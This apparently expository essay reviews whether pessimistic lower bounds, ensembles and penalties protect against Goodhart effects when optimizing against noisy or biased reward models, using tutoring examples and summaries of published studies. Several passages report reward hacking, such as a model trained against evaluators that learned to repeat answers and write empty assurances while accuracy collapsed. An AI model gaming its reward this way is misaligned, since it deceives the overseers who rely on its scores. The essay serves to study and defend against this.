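Suppose there are 10,000 options and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is normal, the formula for covering all options at once with a 5% chance of failure gives a width of about 4.9. If the noise instead has a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, about two options should have scores more than 10 points too high. A width of 4.9 leaves their lower bounds at least 5 points above their true values, so picking the option with the highest lower bound will tend to select one of them. Keeping the chance of failure at 5% would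 take a width of about 35, which would make most bounds useless.

Pessimism does better if each option has several measurements and the width is calculated from that option's own scatter. Suppose a clerk's mistake adds 160 points to the result of one of the 16 pupils in programme B's trial. The mean rises from 14 to 24, but the standard error typically rises from 5 to about 11.2, so the lower bound falls from 4 to 1.6. The bound falls because one very large error among n measurements adds about as much to the standard error as to the mean, and the rule subtracts two standard errors. If the department had used the usual standard deviation of 20 for all pupils, the bound would have risen to 14, and B would have beaten A because of the clerk's mistake.

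The minimum over several scores has a similar advantage. Suppose four evaluators score each of the 10,000 options, with independent errors from the same t distribution. A 5% guarantee then requires a width of about 14 for the average score but only 1.4 for the minimum, because the minimum is too high only if all four evaluators overrate the same option. A median would give part of this protection without lowering every score. But the calculation relies heavily on independent errors, which are unlikely in reward models trained on the same judgements.

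A single score for an option gives no scatter from which to estimate its noise. The effect of strong selection then depends on the tails of the noise and of the true value V. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider accepting every option whose proxy score U exceeds a threshold, when the noise is independent of V. They prove that if the noise has a sufficiently light tail and V has no upper limit, the average V of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the noise has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average instead approaches that of all options, so extreme selection is no better than choosing at random.

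Even when the second result holds, an intermediate threshold can do better than an extreme one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a goal limited to values between 0 and 1, with noise whose tail follows a power law. As the threshold rises, the average goal first increases, then drops sharply. Their rule of thumb for such noise is that even with a correlation of 0.99 between score and goal, the chooser should not be more selective than taking the top 14%. If both the goal and the noise follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the score remains an excellent guide at the top. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found the same pattern under repeated selection, where the average skill of the surviving people and firms can rise at first but eventually decline.

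El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is lower. The very highest scores then come mostly from terrible options, and the average goal among the selected options falls without limit. A width based on the variance is the same for every option, so the pessimistic rule makes the same choice as the plain one.

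Majka and El-Mhamdi classify independent heavy-tailed noise on a light-tailed goal as only a weak Goodhart effect. The strong form, in which the average goal falls to its lowest possible value, appears in their example where large errors tend to come with low values of the goal. In that example, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. So tail thickness alone does not determine the outcome, and a chooser also has to know which options the large errors affect.

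The usual reinforcement learning penalty for moving a language model away from its starting point cannot replace a valid width. Kwa and colleagues show that if the scores of the original model's answers have a heavy tail, a retrained model can have an arbitrarily high average score while its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original is close to zero. Such a model behaves like the original nearly all the time but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. If error causes the heavy tail, the retrained model may be no more useful than the original. Putting an upper limit on the reward prevents this.

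The evidence so far on whether real reward models have such errors is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings with each of two open reward models, used the larger model to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model, and searched for strings with unusually high scores. The score distributions were mostly close to normal. One test was ambiguous, but it used random text, which is less relevant than the text a language model would write. The search found no scores high enough to make the rare-answer strategy work. However, these tests measured scores and could not observe errors directly. Kwa and colleagues also think the independence assumption behind their favourable results is probably false in practice.

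Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more worried. They argue that nobody can find out in advance which kind of tail applies, because nobody can write down the true goal, and that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The first claim is convincing as a warning against relying on variance alone. The second needs more support, since the theorems they cite concern particular families of distributions. Their main reason for it is that errors can grow along any dimension of human preferences that the proxy leaves out, but those errors would be systematic rather than noise.

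## Does pessimism help when optimization leaves the range where the proxy was fitted?

Pessimism helps against extremal Goodhart if, as options become less familiar, the width grows at least as fast as the proxy's error can. A width calculated from noise often grows too slowly, because the calculation assumes that the fitted relation has the right form.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a tutoring programme of h hours a week has a true gain of 1.5h − 0.05h² points. The gain rises to 11.25 points at 15 hours, then falls as pupils tire, reaching zero at 30 hours. The department has results from 108 programmes spread evenly between 0 and 10 hours, each with a standard error of 3 points, and fits a straight line through the origin with a slope of about 1.125. Within the observed range, the line is never wrong by more than 1.25 points, and a test for curvature at the 5% level would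 miss the bend about half the time.

At 30 hours the line predicts a gain of 33.75 points, but the true gain is zero. The slope has a standard error of 0.05, so a width of two standard errors lowers it to 1.025 and gives a lower bound of 30.75 points at 30 hours. The width grows from 1 point at 10 hours to 3 points at 30, while the line's error grows from 1.25 points to 33.75. The bound keeps rising with h, so the pessimistic department picks the most intensive programme on offer, just as it would without the bound. More data from the range where the line was fitted would only bring the bound closer to the line.

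The department can do better with the same data by adding a term in h² and estimating both the slope and the bend. The fitted curve is right on average, but data from 0 to 10 hours constrain the bend only weakly, so the curve's standard error at 30 hours is 17.5 points, compared with 1.5 for the line. The lower bound now peaks just below 10 hours.

The department could also use outside knowledge. Suppose it knows that the gain at 10 hours is 10 points and is rising there by 0.5 points an hour, and it assumes that this rate changes by at most 0.1 with each further hour. Then the gain at x hours beyond 10 is at least

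10 + 0.5x − 0.05x².

This bound peaks at 15 hours and falls to zero at 30. The table compares the three bounds, using the average result of each fit.

| Hours | True gain | Line | Line's lower bound | Fitted curve's lower bound | Bound from limited curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.00 | 11.25 | 10.25 | 8.37 | 10.00 |
| 15 | 11.25 | 16.88 | 15.38 | 5.25 | 11.25 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 22.50 | 20.50 | −3.06 | 10.00 |
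| 30 | 0.00 | 33.75 | 30.75 | −34.99 | 0.00 |

The last bound equals the true gain only because the department allowed for exactly as much curvature as the true curve has. If it had allowed for half as much, the bound would have peaked at 20 hours with a value of 12.5. The true gain there is 10, so the bound would have been invalid, but choosing 20 hours would have been no worse than staying at 10. Allowing for twice as much curvature would have put the peak at 12.5 hours, where the true gain is 10.9. Having some allowance matters more than its exact size, because a width that grows with the square of the distance eventually overtakes an estimate that grows linearly.

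### Too simple a model, or a change of regime

The straight line is a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. A valid bound needs a family of relations that contains the true one, such as all quadratics or all curves with limited bend. With such a family, data from more programmes, or from programmes over a wider range, would narrow the fitted curve's bound around the truth.

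A change of regime is harder to handle with pessimism. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed and height, whose relation changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a model that is correct below the boundary is wrong above it. In the tutoring case, suppose that pupils who get more than 12 hours a week have to drop a school subject, which cuts their gain by 8 points. This sudden drop breaks any limit on curvature, and no number of programmes below 12 hours would reveal it.

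The department would have to assume a limit on how large such a drop could be and subtract that amount from the bound for every option beyond 10 hours. Under the curvature assumption, the best of these options has a bound of 11.25, which is 1.25 points above the known gain at 10 hours, so the department will stay at 10 hours if it thinks a drop of more than 1.25 points is possible. If it cannot set any limit, it will never leave the range of its data. That is safe, but a simple rule against unfamiliar programmes would do the same without calculating bounds.

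### Uncertainty about what the designer meant

Nobody in the tutoring example can allow for a danger they haven't thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers an early proposal for dealing with this problem. In its example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. When the robot later meets lava, her function assigns the lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight in.

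Their method treats the written function as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the setting they had in mind. The probability that a designer with true reward r* writes the function r is taken to be proportional to

exp(β × the average r* that a robot following r would earn in the training setting),

where β stands for the designer's skill. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over true rewards. Because the training setting has no lava, rewards that punish lava explain the written function as well as rewards that ignore it, and both remain plausible. The robot then draws a sample of plausible rewards and takes the path with the best worst case over the sample. In effect, the width is small for grass and large for lava, although nobody had to think of lava.

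Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where lava covered 5% of the test map and none of the training map. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, and did about as well when it saw only a list of 50 numbers for each square. It did worse when the engineer defined her reward function on the output of a classifier that knew only the familiar terrains. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the raw numbers that matched behaviour planned on the classified terrain, and also work out how uncertain to be about that sum.

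The experiments also exposed a problem with worst-case rules in general. Rewards are only meaningful relative to each other, so a designer can put the zero point of each plausible reward function anywhere. Moving these zero points does not affect a robot that maximizes the average reward, but it can change the choice of one that maximizes the worst case. Suppose some plausible reward functions rank action A above action B and others rank B above A. If B is set to zero under all of them, A's worst case is negative, so the robot chooses B. Setting A to zero instead would make it choose A.

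A pessimistic rule of this kind therefore needs a default to compare other options with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three defaults, and the best was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparing with baseline features as one way to compute a cautious plan. The zero point is also arbitrary in reward models for language, because their training fixes only the differences between scores.

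Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method still will not perform well unless its prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their rewards are weighted sums of observed features, so if the robot observed terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no such sum would represent what the designer wants. Their robot would also avoid good things it had never seen, such as a pot of gold.

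### The rise and fall of the true score

Language models give optimization a much larger space in which to leave the range where the proxy was fitted. In 2022, Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of what happens outside that range. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true goal. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on its labels. When they optimized against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

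For best-of-n, a simple formula fits the gold score:

R = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the language model's ordinary ones, and α and β are fitted constants. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The gold score peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, so halving β doubles both the maximum gain and the distance optimization can go before the score declines. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

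Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy's own score as regressional Goodhart, and attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart. In their example, which is again answer length, the proxy extends a trend from its training data to lengths at which extra words no longer help. This interpretation is plausible, but they acknowledge that noise that is not normally distributed might also make the gold score fall.

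If their interpretation is correct, fresh data should help with only one part of the problem. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of retraining the proxy k times during optimization, each time on judgements of the latest answers. Under their assumptions for reinforcement learning, the final score rises by βd log k, but the loss they attribute to noise stays the same. The education department could do something similar by running a trial at 12 hours before it considers 15.

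### Ensembles as a growing width

Coste and colleagues tested a lower bound in a set-up similar to that of Gao and colleagues, who had not tested one. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, most of their proxies had 44 million, and their ensembles had five members. In half the experiments they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training pairs, since human judges disagree at least that often.

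With best-of-n, the gold score did not fall under either the minimum or the variance penalty up to n = 12,500. Final scores were up to about 30% better than those of single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% better with noisy labels. Much of this improvement came from using several models, because the plain average of the five also gained, and its gold score started to fall only when the labels were noisy. In best-of-n, then, pessimism showed its clearest advantage over averaging after the experimenters had added label noise, which is the kind of error that an ensemble detects most easily.

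The reinforcement learning results are more informative about extrapolation. When training maximized the ensemble's average score, disagreement between the members nearly tripled with clean labels and rose about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. Disagreement therefore grew as the answers moved away from the training data, as the width of the fitted curve did in the tutoring example. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, disagreement rose by only about 20%, so the penalty kept the language model near answers on which the members agreed.

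However, the width did not grow fast enough. Both pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. To prevent it, Coste and colleagues had to add a small Kullback–Leibler penalty for diverging from the starting model, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 for the same protection, which noticeably reduced its final performance. These results come from a test in which another reward model served as the goal, and they don't show how far the ensemble's members might extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

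Some guarantees for variance penalties assume that the proxy's errors average zero, which may not hold outside the range where the proxy was fitted. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) models each score as the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero. In its simulated choice among three options, optimizing without regard to variance does worse than the starting policy 39% of the time, and accounting for variance reduces this to 0.15%. But the straight line's error of 33.75 points at 30 hours does not average zero. If the department repeated all 108 trials and fitted a new line, the new line would be wrong by about the same amount in the same direction.

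### Limiting how far the choice can move

A different kind of bound makes no assumption that errors average out. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from ε², the reward model's squared error averaged over the answers that a language model ordinarily writes. This is the distance from the true reward, so it includes systematic error. Let q(y) be the probability that the language model writes answer y, and p(y) the probability that a selection rule returns it. By a standard inequality, the average error of the returned answers is at most

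ε√C, where C = Σ p(y)²/q(y).

C is 1 when the rule leaves the language model's behaviour unchanged, and it grows as the rule concentrates on rare answers. If the rule always returns one answer y, C is 1/q(y) and the width is ε/√q(y). Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1. The width is then 0.2 for an answer the model writes a quarter of the time, and 1 for an answer it writes once in a hundred times. A width of 1 covers the whole range of rewards, so nothing is guaranteed about the rarer answer.

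This explains why best-of-n can fail at large n even if the reward model is accurate on average. Suppose one answer in a thousand is terrible but gets a perfect score. These answers hardly affect the average error, but best-of-n with n = 1,000 will sample at least one 63% of the time, and with n = 10,000 it almost always will. Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, so C can be as large as n and the possible error grows like ε√n.

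The rule that Huang and colleagues propose maximizes the average score minus a penalty proportional to C − 1. It has an exact solution:

p(y) = q(y) × max{0, (r(y) − λ)/β}.

Here r(y) is the score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and λ is a cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. The rule never returns answers that score below λ, and it scales the probability of each other answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds λ. No answer's probability can grow by a factor of more than roughly the maximum reward divided by β, however many candidates the language model writes. If that limit were 10, the terrible answers in the example would come up at most 1% of the time.

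Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β the loss is at most a constant times ε√C*, where C* is the value of C for the good policy used as the comparison. They also prove that no rule can guarantee much better. Best-of-n does not match this guarantee in general, even with the ideal n. For any fixed β, their rule's performance also stays above a minimum as n grows. The guarantee covers a change of regime because it does not rely on extrapolation. The rule works by staying near what the language model already does, as do a Kullback–Leibler penalty and quantilization, which picks at random from the best-scoring share of familiar options. If the department had data only on programmes of up to 10 hours, its version of the rule would never choose a 30-hour programme, but it would not choose a 15-hour one either.

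In the experiments, the benefit of pessimism depended on the task and the reward model. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, pessimism helped most with the weakest of four reward models. Best-of-n with 8,192 candidates lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6%, whereas the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n raised accuracy by 12.1% and 13.1%, and pessimism raised it by 12.0% and 12.4%. On MATH, which contains harder problems, the two rules performed almost equally with the weakest reward model, but with the largest one pessimism raised accuracy by 26.7% and best-of-n by 21.7%. Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each comparison, and many of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that the gap is often small because each answer was either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that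 best-of-n is already close to optimal in that case.

### Using unfamiliarity as a penalty

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that that rule is too conservative, because it restricts all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. The paper instead gives each answer its own width. It adapts a technique for making learning agents curious, which gives an agent extra reward for reaching situations that a predictor predicts poorly. The paper reverses the sign, so an answer loses points for being hard to predict.

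1. They take the reward model's internal features, meaning the list of numbers that it has computed for an answer after its first ten layers.
2. They train a second, simpler network to predict these features, using answers that the language model wrote to GSM8K training problems. No one has to label the answers.
3. For each new candidate, they measure the squared difference between the predicted and actual features.
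4. They put this error on the same scale as the reward score, subtract a multiple of it, and return the candidate with the highest result.

The predictor's error should grow as answers become less like those it was trained on. Yu and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters, using new GSM8K problems, the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from outside mathematics. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K. Each cell of the table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

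| Test set | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the method worked as a lower bound should. The reward model's accuracy fell by nearly 8 points from its peak, and the penalty prevented most of that fall while keeping some of the benefit of the reward model's scores. On the other two test sets, choosing by the penalty alone worked best.

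That result is hard to call a success for lower bounds, because the chooser did better using the allowance for error alone than when it also used the estimate. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was worse than useless at n = 512, since the answers it scored highest were almost always wrong. Subtracting the penalty helped, but accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% as n grew. The combined score cannot have been a tight lower bound on quality. The reward model's errors had grown faster than the width, as the line's error did in the tutoring example.

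The penalty alone carried some information about which answers were right. On BigBench-Hard, it reached 22.1% accuracy at n = 512. A single random answer cannot have had an accuracy much above 17.3%, the reward model's best result at any n, because at n = 1 there is only one candidate and every method returns it. The penalty was therefore better than a random choice by about 5 points or more. On MATH-500, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of only 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

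Yu and colleagues explain the result by saying that the reward model overrates superficial signs of quality on unfamiliar problems, while the penalty favors familiar patterns. Their examples suggest that one of those patterns is the format of the answer. The instructions for GSM8K required the final number on a marked last line. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without this line first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, a correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues also say that most answers to easy problems contain the right number, and that the penalty filters out those that ignore the format.

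In every example shown, the answer that the penalty favours is correct and properly formatted, and the one it rejects is neither, so the examples cannot separate better reasoning from better formatting. Grading the answers on content alone would show how much of the improvement remains. If most of it comes from format, the penalty is making up for a requirement that the reward model did not account for, and it can do so because the language model usually follows the instructions. Where the language model's typical answer is wrong, a penalty that favours typical answers would favour the wrong answer.

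Two further experiments show that the width depends on both the features being predicted and the strength of the predictor. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialized network, the penalty helped much less. At its best setting, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 74.9%, against 81.0% with the reward model's own features. A more powerful predictor, with about half the prediction error of a simplified one, also did slightly worse, reaching 80.2% instead of 82.2%. Yu and colleagues think it had become too good at predicting the features of unfamiliar answers as well. The width thus relies on the predictor failing on unfamiliar answers, and nothing in the training ensures that its errors there are as large as the reward model's.

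The method provably works in a simplified setting where the proxy and the true reward are both linear functions of an answer's features. The true reward depends only on a set of familiar directions, along which the proxy is exactly right, and all of the proxy's error lies in the remaining directions. The prediction error then approximates an answer's distance from the familiar directions, and a large enough multiple of that distance is a valid width. The method's loss stays below a fixed limit as n grows, while the loss of ordinary best-of-n keeps increasing. The proof assumes that the reward model makes no mistakes about familiar answers. If the reward model learned from its training comparisons to overrate confident or flattering answers, and the language model often writes such answers, the predictor would reproduce their features accurately and the penalty would be close to zero.

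## Can disagreement among evaluators reveal an error they share?

Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal an error only if some members do not make it, so a lower bound based on disagreement misses any error they all share, whatever its cause. Reward models trained on the same human judgements all learn the same labelling mistakes, which is a regressional problem. They may also extend the same trend too far, reward the same feature that correlates with quality without causing it, or be vulnerable to the same manipulation.

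### What averaging removes and what disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab write the error that judge j makes about an answer as

eⱼ = c + uⱼ.

The shared part, c, is the same for every judge, while the individual part, uⱼ, differs between them. All the parts vary from answer to answer, average zero, and are independent of each other. Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. For J judges,

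variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Averaging J judges' scores divides the individual variance by J but leaves the shared variance unchanged. Disagreement depends only on the individual variance, because a shared error moves every score and their mean by the same amount. The table shows this for four judges with an individual variance of 1. The last row assumes normally distributed errors and that the answer with the highest mean score is chosen from 1,000 equally good answers.

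| | No shared error | Shared variance of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disagreement | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Variance of the mean's error | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Average overstatement of the winner | 1.6 | 3.6 |

The winner's overstatement more than doubles while the judges' disagreement stays the same. If the errors are normal, the judges disagree no more about the winner than about other answers, because their disagreement is independent of the error in their mean score. Afrin and Shihab prove a general limit for such a search. Apart from any constant error, the winner's score among K answers exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average. If the errors are normal, v is the variance in the table's second row.

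A width calculated from disagreement fails for the same reason. The standard error of the mean, estimated from the scatter of the four scores, is 0.5, but a shared error raises the true figure to 1.12. A lower bound two estimated standard errors below the mean is then too high for 19% of answers, instead of the expected 2% or so. A larger ensemble makes this worse. With 100 judges, the estimated standard error falls to 0.1 while the true one stays at about 1, so the bound is too high for 42% of answers.

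Disagreement can also make an accurate panel look unreliable. Four judges with an individual variance of 4 and no shared error would disagree four times as much as the judges in the table. But the error of their mean would have a variance of 1, compared with 1.25 for the panel with the shared error.

### Why the scores alone cannot settle the matter

A cleverer formula would not help, because Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores can identify a shared error. Judge j's score for option a is its true value plus the judge's error:

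rⱼ(a) = V(a) + eⱼ(a).

Take any function h(a) that averages zero over the options. Add it to the true value and subtract it from every judge's error:

V′(a) = V(a) + h(a) and e′ⱼ(a) = eⱼ(a) − h(a).

The two changes cancel, so V′(a) + e′ⱼ(a) = rⱼ(a), and every judge gives every option the same score as before. The mean, the minimum and the disagreement are therefore unchanged, although the true values and the error in the judges' mean are different. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which set of values is the true one.

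Suppose four reviewers score two tutoring programmes for lasting learning:

| | Intensive programme | Ordinary programme |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 7, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 6, 5, 7 |
| True value if the reviewers are right on average | 7 | 6 |
| Their errors in that case | 0, −1, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −1, +1 |
| True value if they all favour intensity | 5 | 8 |
| Their errors in that case | +2, +1, +2, +3 | −2, −2, −3, −1 |

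The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all select the intensive programme. That choice is right if the reviewers are right on average, but it loses 3 points if they share a taste for intensity, and the department would see the same eight numbers in both cases.

The proof allows h to be any function, so a chooser who can rule some functions out may learn more. Some statistical methods do this by assuming a structure for the judges' errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* models the dependence between judges, because a method that wrongly assumes independence can assign high confidence to the wrong verdict. The conclusions depend on whether the assumed structure is right, and the chooser cannot fully confirm that from the scores.

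Subtracting the largest plausible shared error from every score could make the lower bound valid, but it would not change the choice, because every score would fall by the same amount. To choose better, the department would need to know which programmes its reviewers are likely to overrate.

### What outside evidence can add

An answer key for mathematics problems can show whether evaluators share an error, because it gives the true value V for some options. A study that follows tutored pupils for several years could do the same. Without such evidence, people often compare a panel with an outside judge, whose score is V + η, where η is that judge's own error.

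Subtracting the outside judge's score from judge j's score leaves eⱼ − η. The outside judge's error, η, therefore enters the comparison with every panel member and looks exactly like an error they share. If the four judges in the earlier example have no shared error but η has a variance of 1, the variance of their mean's error appears to be 1.25. It would also appear to be 1.25 if the outside judge were perfect and the panel's shared error had a variance of 1.

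The opposite mistake occurs if the outside judge has the same bias as the panel. The shared bias then cancels in the subtraction, and the panel appears to be free of it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this mistake. All nine language-model judges in the study gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

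Afrin and Shihab show that two outside sources can solve the problem of noise. For each answer, the chooser calculates the panel's error relative to each source and multiplies the two results. If the sources' errors are independent of each other and of the panel's, they drop out when the products are averaged, and the average equals the variance of the panel's error. In a simulation where that variance was 0.625, the estimate stayed within 0.002 of it however noisy the sources were.

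Independent sources are hard to find in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which have no answer key, so they tended to rank answers to those prompts in opposite orders. Afrin and Shihab also tried using an answer key as one source and a reward model as the other, but 80 pairs of answers produced a guarantee no tighter than the range of possible scores. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

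### Ensembles with separate pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of shared error in reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, they asked whether an ensemble works better when its members share less of their training. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

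On held-out data of the familiar kind, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. In best-of-n, however, two models with different pretraining picked a different answer out of 16 more than half the time on two of the tasks. Pretraining had evidently produced differences that the usual accuracy test did not detect, and these differences made ensembles more useful. For summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model compared the selected summary with one from the starting model, and preferred the selected one at these rates:

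- 90% for an ensemble whose members had different pretraining
- 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning
- 85.3% for an average single reward model

The more diverse ensembles still shared important errors. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, roughly 50% of answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. On the third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

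These figures do not directly measure lost quality, because a list is not necessarily a worse answer. But the ensemble's members all rewarded lists, even though the human judgements showed no preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers in their training data, but that far from it, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. This would also explain why pessimism added little. Subtracting the standard deviation was seldom better than taking the plain mean, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the other rules.

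### Pessimistic rules and mixed panels in 2026

Afrin and Shihab compared the rules again in 2026, using five reward models and 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. On 120 test problems, the plain mean selected a correct answer 12 times, the minimum and a penalty for disagreement 13 times each, and the best single reward model 9 times. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the problems, so every rule selected a wrong answer on most of the problems where a correct one was available.

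A difference of one problem is no evidence that pessimism helps, though the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The language model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of the problems, so the rules had few chances to differ. Using several judges had a clearer benefit. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge did, and they overstated the winner's score by less.

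Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the language model adapts to its evaluators. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems without giving it the answers. An evaluator read each solution, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" With a single evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to write empty assurances that its conclusion was the only logical one.

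Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, the model itself and three models from other developers. Training became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found formulaic arguments that most of the evaluators accepted. Each reward is the logarithm of a probability, so the average already gives extra weight to an evaluator that assigns a low probability. If three evaluators assign 99% and the fourth assigns 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had assigned about 31%. Using the lowest of the four rewards might have delayed the collapse, because some evaluators did not accept the bad arguments, but they did not test this.

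A small amount of outside evidence worked much better. When a single evaluator had the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The model in training could not identify which problems came with an answer, so an empty argument could lose reward on any problem.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Measurements show that evaluators from different companies make many of the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random wrong choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even across different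 companies and designs. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into an effective number of judges. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In the earlier example with a shared variance of 1, the correlation is 0.5, so the four judges count as 1.6.

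Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above about 2.6. Choosing one judge from each family did not help, and asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. Methods that weighted the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, except for one method that helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

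A bound based on disagreement would have zero width for the 319 items on which all nine judges agreed, yet the panel was wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of these errors are debatable, because people also disagreed about many items. But ambiguity cannot be the main explanation, because on a separate test with fixed right answers, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges.

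Shared errors can also make judges reject good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer factual questions or to reply "I don't know" when unsure. Strict judges from four developers all tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases.

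The training set included only 12 questions about capitals of former states that the model already answered correctly. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of those answers. Two models were trained on that vote. On questions that had not appeared in training, one refused to give 85% of the former capitals it had known, and the other refused 95%. Taking the minimum of the judges' scores, which requires every judge to accept an answer, would have rejected at least as many correct answers at the same thresholds.

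### Would more diverse evaluators help?

Supporters of ensembles can fairly reply that most of these panels were not very diverse. If even one evaluator avoids an error, the error shows up as disagreement. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation to 0.20 would make nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, up from 2.2. Panels of human annotators were equivalent to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the panels of language models.

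Disagreement can also be useful when a panel has only two members. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using two judges from different companies to score its answers. Averaging the judges' scores gave a result of 0.307 on a health benchmark, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the result to 0.347. A version that used a different pair of judges and also gave more weight to the more confident judge reached 0.364.

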